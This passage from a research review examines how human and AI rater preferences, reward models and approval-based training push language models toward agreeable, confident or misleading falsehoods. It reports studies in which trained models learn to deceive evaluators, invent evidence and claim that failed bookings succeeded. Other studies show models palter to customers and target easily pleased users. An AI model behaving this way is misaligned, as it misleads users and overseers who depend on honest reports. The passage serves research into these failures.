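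The advantage of negative content has the best chance of carrying over to raters. It appeared in both of Acerbi's tasks and was about as large for anonymous sharing as for sharing with friends, so it probably doesn't depend on pleasing an audience. Fay and colleagues also found it in people who, like raters, had no listener in front of them.

A reward model trained to predict anonymous sharing, as Meta trained one to predict hearts, would score Acerbi's negative story about 0.64 points above the neutral one, because that is the difference in their log-odds of being shared. This gap is about half the 1.30-point advantage that true headlines had over false ones. It is probably an upper limit for raters, because they judge how good an answer is, not whether it would make a good post.

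Paid raters may even prefer positive stories. InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted, which is a little like deciding what to tell a stranger, and people tend to choose positive stories for strangers. Nobody seems to have tested whether that preference extends to rating. Unlike a paid rater, a parent who asks about sugar is judging a warning that concerns their own child. They may reward it because of negatively biased credulity, whether or not they would enjoy retelling it.

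Content biases can also influence a model before any rater sees its answers. Like familiar misconceptions, stories that spread well may be common in the training data, which would make the model more likely to repeat them from the start. The effect would be strongest for claims that people repeat as fact. If most people who mention a widespread rumour say it is false, the model may learn the correction instead.

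### What language models retell

In an early experiment, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether content biases appear in a language model's own writing. For *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, they gave the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 stories from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to shorten each one. They then asked it to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all, and ran five chains for each story.

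In one story, a girl flying to Australia was upgraded to business class but sat near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones. It mostly interpreted ambiguous details negatively, as people had done. One such detail was a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping her or stealing it. ChatGPT also favoured gossip, details that fitted gender stereotypes and some impossible biological events, such as hairs turning into spiders.

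The largest effect concerned threats. The text described a product that a friend wanted to buy, such as a new brand of running shoe. ChatGPT kept far more of the warnings, such as the risk of a sprained ankle, than of the minor complaints and neutral facts. A bias in what a model keeps does not necessarily favour falsehoods, and this one may have been good judgment, since someone buying shoes needs to know about sprained ankles more than about a smell.

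Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so an ordinary request was enough to produce them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training data. A language model has no evolved fear of danger itself, but it was trained on a great deal of text by people who have that fear. But the experiment can't rule out a contribution from human feedback, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with RLHF. Comparing the model before and after RLHF would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the training data.

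Later work shows that the result depends on the model and the task. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3. The models had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. To see whether different texts ended up alike, the researchers fitted a line to each property, such as toxicity (rude or disrespectful language):

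$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If the slope $s$ is close to zero, a chain ends in about the same place wherever it starts. Perez and colleagues call this end point an attractor. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. Fine-tuning could change both the strength and the position of an attractor, so what a model tends to write doesn't depend only on the text it first learned from.

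Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a different pattern from the one in early ChatGPT. They ran chains of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking it each time to share the important parts of a message with the next AI. Emotional texts became calmer, and morally charged negative emotions faded most. Texts that began either very certain or very tentative ended up moderately confident.

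One of the texts was an invented news report about a plan to renovate public libraries. About nine of its 26 pieces of information survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last. Quotations, survey figures and expressions of doubt, including a councillor's warning that the budget was likely to increase, disappeared much sooner. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader restored almost nothing.

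This doesn't prove that newer models have lost the bias towards negative events. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the emotional tone of the writing, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events stayed in the story. A model could keep the event of the child being sick at the party but describe it calmly. The studies also used different instructions and chain lengths, and neither shows how much of the result came from raters' preferences.

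Readers of the final texts in the Gemini chains found them more credible and polished than other readers found the originals, but they remembered fewer facts and got a less balanced picture. A similar process could turn "one small study suggests that sugar may affect some children, but trials disagree" into "research links sugar to children's behaviour". The second version is misleading but lacks the shock or outrage that makes false news spread. If Pfänder and Altay are right that a sensational tone helps people recognise false headlines, raters would be less likely to catch a falsehood written this way.

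## What raters and reward models prefer in AI-written text

Researchers have also directly studied what raters approve of in AI-written text. Some look for features that the preferred answers in large collections of ratings share. Others change one feature of an answer and ask people which version they prefer. Researchers have studied agreement with the user the most.

### Agreement with the user

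In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also helped. An answer with a six-point advantage wins 56% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24.

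They also ran a test much like the parent's question about sugar. A user states one of 266 misconceptions, and the reply either corrects it in a few words, corrects it with an explanation, or agrees with it convincingly. Each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts, so these replies were unusually good. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually beat the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost 45% of the time. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for explanation, and a true answer can compete much better if it gives reasons.

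Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were judging replies to somebody else's mistake. A user who holds the misconception might choose the correction less often.

The first analysis doesn't account for the fact that agreeing with a user is often correct, as when a parent says that sugar is bad for teeth. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test examples. They applied it to Anthropic's crowdworker data, to votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

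| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

The last column shows the reward gap implied by the wins and losses, excluding ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for more agreeable answers weak, and found it was often largest where the user was right. On valid factual claims, for example, more agreeable answers won about 14 percentage points more often than they lost in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters like flattery and models learn it from them.

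Whether a gap counts as "weak" depends on how hard the training pushes. At $b = 10$, a gap of 0.36 would raise agreement from 30% of answers to 94%, while a gap of 0.10 would raise it only to 54%. Much of that agreement would be deserved, but a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward it when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out this danger.

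In a worrying exception, when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23 points more often than it lost. The margin was 3 points for Anthropic's crowdworkers and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so the larger margin fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the kinds of claims people made.

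Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions where the user was definitely wrong. In some prompts the user suggested an incorrect answer but admitted being unsure. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored all 128. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

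Correction therefore scored higher on the other 60–70% of prompts. This roughly fits the headline experiments, where truth had a larger advantage than political agreement. The measured gaps also predicted the effect of selection. As Shapira and colleagues increased N in best-of-N sampling, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the rest.

An overall rate of sycophancy can hide this split. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward gap is +0.4 on 35% of prompts and −0.4 on the other 65%, and that the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time in both groups. At $b = 10$, the overall rate rises only to 34%, but the model now agrees 96% of the time on the first group and less than 1% of the time on the second. If Sharma and colleagues' results are a guide, the first group will be the misconceptions that are hardest to refute.

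### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Praising a user is different from agreeing with a false claim, and people may reward praise less than is often assumed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or more like a list. One flattering answer about the benefits of exercise congratulated the user on an "insightful question". The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair.

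People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did much the same. But three AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with judges like these could end up with a more flattering chatbot.

The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. The AI judges also favoured vague answers much more than people did. The reward models may have learned their preference for jargon from a slight human preference in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time. A reward model trained on such data can learn to score any answer slightly higher for using jargon.

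The reward models' preference for vague answers matters more for truth. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. But people in the experiment didn't share the reward models' preference, so some of the falsehoods a model learns from a reward model may reflect only a slight human weakness, or none at all.

None of the rewrites was meant to change whether an answer was true, so the experiment measures only the appeal of each style.

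### Confident wording and missed errors

Confidence could help a falsehood more directly, by stopping raters from noticing it. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample of about 60 answers in each style.

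| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column, which divides the first figure by the second, is a rough estimate that assumes the crowdworkers' marks were all correct. The samples were small, and individual crowdworkers may have caught more than the combined verdicts show, but the difference between 57% and 9% is very large. In the earlier example, a falsehood with an appeal of 0.5 started to lose once about one rater in five caught it, so a change of tone could easily move a falsehood across that threshold.

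The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which makes the result more worrying. Raters who only have to pick the better answer will probably check less.

Other crowdworkers gave the answers an overall score, and more assertive answers scored higher. The correlation was 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused which. In an earlier experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question. A statement doesn't become false because it answers a different question, so the crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer probably affected how they judged its accuracy.

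The evidence is less clear on whether raters penalise honest doubt. Hosking and colleagues found that answers designed to sound unsure got the lowest scores. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. The unsure answers in the first study were also meant to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic, and 24% of them were refusals. People may dislike that kind of evasion but not mind a sentence that begins "trials suggest".

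### Citations and length

Citations should make false claims easier to catch, but many users seem to reward them even when they are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who had put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, an automated system checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

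An irrelevant citation was therefore associated with winning almost as strongly as a relevant one. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's crowdworkers liking dead links.

Scientists seem harder to impress with citations. Researchers comparing answers to scientific questions on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform, preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content. Answers with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a wider range of sources raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match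 the reference list.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews, where the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes, even when the text discussed each reference only briefly. This may be because a review with more references usually covers more research, an advantage that Hou and colleagues tried to remove from their estimate. It could also matter that readers expect a literature review to be full of references. An ordinary user's question about sugar is closer to the Search Arena case, so a list of loosely related studies would probably help a false answer.

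Raters also favor length in itself. Its coefficient was 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, but only 0.14 among the researchers in SciArena. In Search Arena, it was about half as large for simple factual questions as for questions in general, perhaps because people who want a yes or no have less patience for a long answer.

Raters don't necessarily read all of a long answer. Mouse tracking in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) showed that they tended to skip the later part of answers, especially answers they rejected. They were also more likely to reread the answer they chose than the one they rejected, as if to confirm their choice. A long answer can therefore look thorough to raters who have barely checked its last few claims.

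### How firmly raters hold their choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of short AI answers and sometimes to explain their choice. Four times for each person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it in people choosing between photographs of faces.

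In one case, a participant picked an answer connecting the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet outshone only by the sun and moon. The participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

Choice blindness suggests that many choices rest on slight preferences, which a confident tone or an extra citation can more easily change. It also suggests that a rater's written reason is poor evidence that they checked anything. It doesn't in itself put wrong labels into the training data, because the swap happened after the choice, and it isn't evidence about whether people lean towards falsehoods. Some participants were also not fully blind to the swaps, as 40% showed some awareness of them, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

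Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by swapping the winner and loser in part of Anthropic's crowdworker data. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller of two models' accuracy at predicting the correct choice by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily miss. Swapping 16% halved the average difference between that model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's average difference halved at 33%.

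Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, both reward models lost nearly all of what they should have learned. Swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. This is a problem for reward models trained on the judgments of credulous raters, because a true answer and a well-written falsehood will often be a close pair. Real raters wouldn't get every close pair wrong, so the experiment shows something near the worst case.

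Reward models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped at random. Random errors hide evidence about quality, and a simple pattern like length is easier to pick out from what remains. So even raters whose mistakes cancel out can make a reward model more biased.

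### AI judges under pressure

AI judges, like people, can hold their choices weakly. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers in 200 pairs each, then told them, without any argument, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some that resisted seem to have done so mainly by looking back at what they had written. When DeepSeek-R1 at first gave only the letter of its choice, without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

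Social pressure worked much better. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. In the 13 models that received this message as intended, the median switching rate was 91.4%. The same models would often have rejected a false statement about their choice, so they had not simply lost track of what they chose.

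Although nobody normally argues with an AI judge during training, the conversation it judges often includes a user's opinion, which may exert some of the same pressure. This could be one reason the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment preferred flattering answers, although neither study tested this. Wu's models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest current models may be harder to sway.

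AI judges can also be swayed by false signs of authority. *Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a comparison of human and AI judges by Chen and colleagues, which found that judges overlooked misinformation and were influenced by appeals to authority and attractive formatting. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) built on their method to test whether AI judges favour answers with added book citations, web references or quotations from famous people. A judge that can't open a source can't directly check whether a reference is real. In Hou and colleagues' study, a wider range of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with four AI judges that had no access to the sources, compared with 1.8 points when human researchers judged.

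### Alarming, novel and disgusting falsehoods

None of these studies measured whether raters approve of alarming, novel or disgusting falsehoods more than dull ones. This is a serious gap because what people believe and share is least reliable as a guide to rater approval for these three kinds of falsehood.

The closest evidence suggests that familiar wording wins more approval than surprising wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that found a preference for familiar text in human preference data, and other work in which AI judges preferred text they found easy to predict. One judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to less predictable human writing. But a shocking claim can be written in predictable prose, so these findings don't show whether raters like surprising *claims*.

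*Justice or Prejudice?* lists a preference for certain emotional tones among the possible biases of AI judges. A claim can be alarming even when its tone is calm, as in "Sugar may cause lasting changes in a child's brain."

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. To measure the appeal of alarm, researchers could write a mild and an alarming version of the same false answer and ask raters to choose between them. Raters could then compare each version with the true answer, which would show whether alarm makes them more or less likely to catch the error. About 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. They should cover many questions, or the result could depend on one peculiar story, as Acerbi's result on disgust may have. The same design would work for novelty and disgust, and for AI judges as well as people.

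## Experiments that trained models to win approval or persuade

Studies of raters show which answers training would reward, but not what a model learns to write in response. Several research teams have therefore trained models to win approval or persuade, and measured which falsehoods became more common. Most used small models and simulated judges. One team tested its models on real people, and other researchers have since challenged its result.

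### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A reward model scored it, trained on either people's judgments of such arguments or votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

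People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about the passages, with the text in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned extra pay for correct judgments. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right.

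| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wrong approvals rose by 24.1 points with the specialised reward model and by 18.3 points for programs, while the models barely became more accurate. The raters had not grown careless, since they used their full three minutes on the passages before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

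After training, the wrong answers that raters accepted no longer had obvious faults. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end up supporting the other, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model argued consistently and backed its answers with more convincing invented evidence, or with real sentences picked from the passage because they seemed to support the answer. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research papers, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

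After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and approvals of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem, and that training alone doesn't make errors more convincing.

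### The dispute over the missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) originally hoped to build on this experiment. When they repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the training code. The passages, usually stories, averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the code cut each one to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model mostly had to guess. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

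Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%).

They reran only one of the three settings, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and had no people judge the answers, so their result doesn't show whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they did not repeat the programming experiment, so they cast less doubt on its result than on the reading result.

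One of their checks weakens the original claim less than they suggest. They used the newer model but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that was given no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward rose, which is what the original paper warned about. They define "reward hacking" as a rising reward with *falling* accuracy, so they say it had disappeared.

The original authors replied that the restrictions were part of the design. A reward model without the story stands in for a person who has no time to read a long source, and developers with limited computing power often have to shorten texts. They still call the misleading behavior unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned the restrictions, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had other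 help in checking arguments.

The reply is a better defense of the reward model than of the shortened stories. Many raters can't check an answer, but a developer has little reason to train a model on questions the model has no way of answering. The two results suggest that training on approval rewards convincing errors when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, and mostly rewards the truth when both have them. The parent's question about sugar falls in between, because the model has the trials in its training data but the parent hasn't read them.

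### When only the model has the facts

A shopping assistant is a simple example of this in-between case. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama models a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. They trained the models on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat, before the customer found out whether the product was any good. A larger Llama model played the customer, so the training used no human approval.

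In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same team tested what these assistants told customers about a feature the customers had asked for, such as 8K resolution in a television. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The table shows how often one assistant said the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the product table told the assistant | Before training | After training |
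|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

False claims were more common before training when the table didn't mention the feature, and training multiplied their odds by about 21, compared with 16 when the table ruled the feature out. In terms of the earlier formula, both kinds of falsehood had a large reward gap, only slightly larger where the assistant lacked the facts. Most of the 17-point difference in the final rates comes from the starting rates. A model may therefore fill gaps in its knowledge with pleasing guesses before it often contradicts what it has read, even if both earn about equal approval.

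The training did not seem to leave the model confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts that statement to a customer. The index is 0 when the model's claims perfectly follow or perfectly reverse its beliefs, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

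An AI judge also counted four kinds of misleading language. In the shopping chats, paltering (using true statements to mislead) rose by 57.8%, claims without evidence by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. But on a broader set of advice questions, all four rose by 8–10%, and on political questions weasel words rose most. People who labelled the same texts agreed only a little better than chance, so small differences between the categories are unreliable.

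Paltering also became the most harmful of the four. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at 1 if the customer got the cheapest suitable product, at −1 if the product lacked the feature, and at 0 if the customer bought nothing. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before training. After training, the loss was 0.89, well above the 0.53 for claims without evidence. A chatbot could palter about sugar by accurately reporting that many parents notice wild behavior at birthday parties and leaving out the trials, and a rater who checked every sentence would find nothing false.

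Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two assistants. One had learned from ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the chat, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out something about how the purchase turned out.

| Assistant trained on | Satisfaction at the end of the chat (1–5) | Satisfaction after learning the outcome | Buyers who returned the product |
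|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first assistant badly misled people, but at the end of the chat they liked it only 0.05 points more than the honest one, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Human ratings might therefore have pushed the assistant towards false claims much more weakly than the simulated customer's ratings did. The experiment shows how far a model will go in making false claims when its judge strongly rewards good news, but it doesn't show that people would reward good news as strongly.

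The experiment's design also limited which kind of falsehood could win approval. Customers wanted a feature, so the lie that pleased them was always that the product had it. A parent who already suspects that sugar is harmful might be just as pleased by a false warning about it, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with warnings.

### Users who are easy to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an older set of experiments with simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers chose. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings written by other language models. Llama gave the users advice, talked with them about personal problems, discussed politics and booked travel for them.

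The model was already highly sycophantic on political questions at the start, and it became more so until it agreed with even the most extreme views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the model lower if it admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this sort of concealment when raters see only part of what an AI does.

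Williams and colleagues then tried removing conversations that another AI judged harmful from the training data. In the booking case, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead. A doubt about the weather at the destination is harder to flag as false than a claim to have booked a nonexistent ticket. As with Wen and colleagues' programs, a check removed the errors it could detect, and training still favored the errors it missed.

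In the conversations about personal problems, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, and the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it responded appropriately to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed. A developer who calculated one reward gap for all users would find a strong preference for good advice and miss the few users who rewarded the opposite.

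Paid raters offer some protection because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn to exploit weaknesses that are common among raters. The protection is weaker when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because the prompts may reveal what the rater believes.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers created the easily pleased users themselves, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The training also rewarded the model directly for pleasing these users. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model treats easily pleased users than of how common such users are.

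### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win the approval of simulated buyers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two drafts, and the model learned to imitate the one that most of them preferred. In a second version of the training, whose results are in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

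| Content that GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, and report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, or 3.1 percentage points. Populist rhetoric rose by about as many points, but by only 12% in relative terms, because it was common from the start. Whether populism or disinformation grew more depends on the measure, as in the invented example of agreement and false alarms.

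The increases are small partly because the pressure was weak. The model chose from only two drafts at a time and went through about a thousand examples once. Some counts are also tiny. If the sales figures come from all 1,024 test products, the number of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about nine to thirteen, and its pitches hardly became more popular.

Many of the new falsehoods were small, specific additions. One product description didn't give the material of a watch case, but the trained model's pitch described it as silicone. An article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the model's post put the toll at 80. Neither invention makes the text much more exciting. They may be a side effect of a preference for concrete writing, just as a preference for vividness can make false answers about sugar more common.

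The rise in populist rhetoric is the closest these experiments come to testing outrage. Before training, the model wrote a campaign statement that praised a candidate for defending the Constitution. After training, its version attacked the "radical progressive left" for assaulting the Constitution. This is more a change of tone than a false claim, but an audience that rewards the tone could also reward invented threats that fit it.

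Disinformation in Llama's posts fell while the posts became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.25. Very few of those pitches misrepresented anything, so people must mostly have preferred other changes in the writing.

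### Rewarding changes of mind

Training a model to change people's minds should favour partly different falsehoods from training it to win their approval. If a parent believes that sugar is to blame, a model can win approval by agreeing, but it has to argue against that belief to change the parent's mind.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's. Models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values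 worked less well than instructions to use facts. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The researchers also estimated that an AI whose model, instructions and training were all chosen to maximise persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, with 29.7% inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

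The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, a method that closely resembles best-of-N sampling. With open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make them more persuasive. Choosing replies with the reward model increased persuasion much less in the leading commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

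The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness. A long list of true facts might therefore persuade just as well, but a reward for changing minds does not favor such a list if errors don't reduce the reward.

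In a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. AI models, including versions of Claude and GPT, still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

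The models' advantage came largely from how much they could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Because both limits were applied together, the experiment can't show which mattered more, but length seems more likely given the earlier result on the number of claims.

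Raters and audiences therefore both seem to be swayed by a mass of apparent evidence that they have little time to check. But a reward for approval encourages a model to leave a mistaken belief alone, whereas a reward for persuasion is highest when the model overturns a belief, whether true or false.

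## What happened in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a model that it had trained partly on the approval of real users. The company withdrew the model within days for being too agreeable.

### The GPT-4o update

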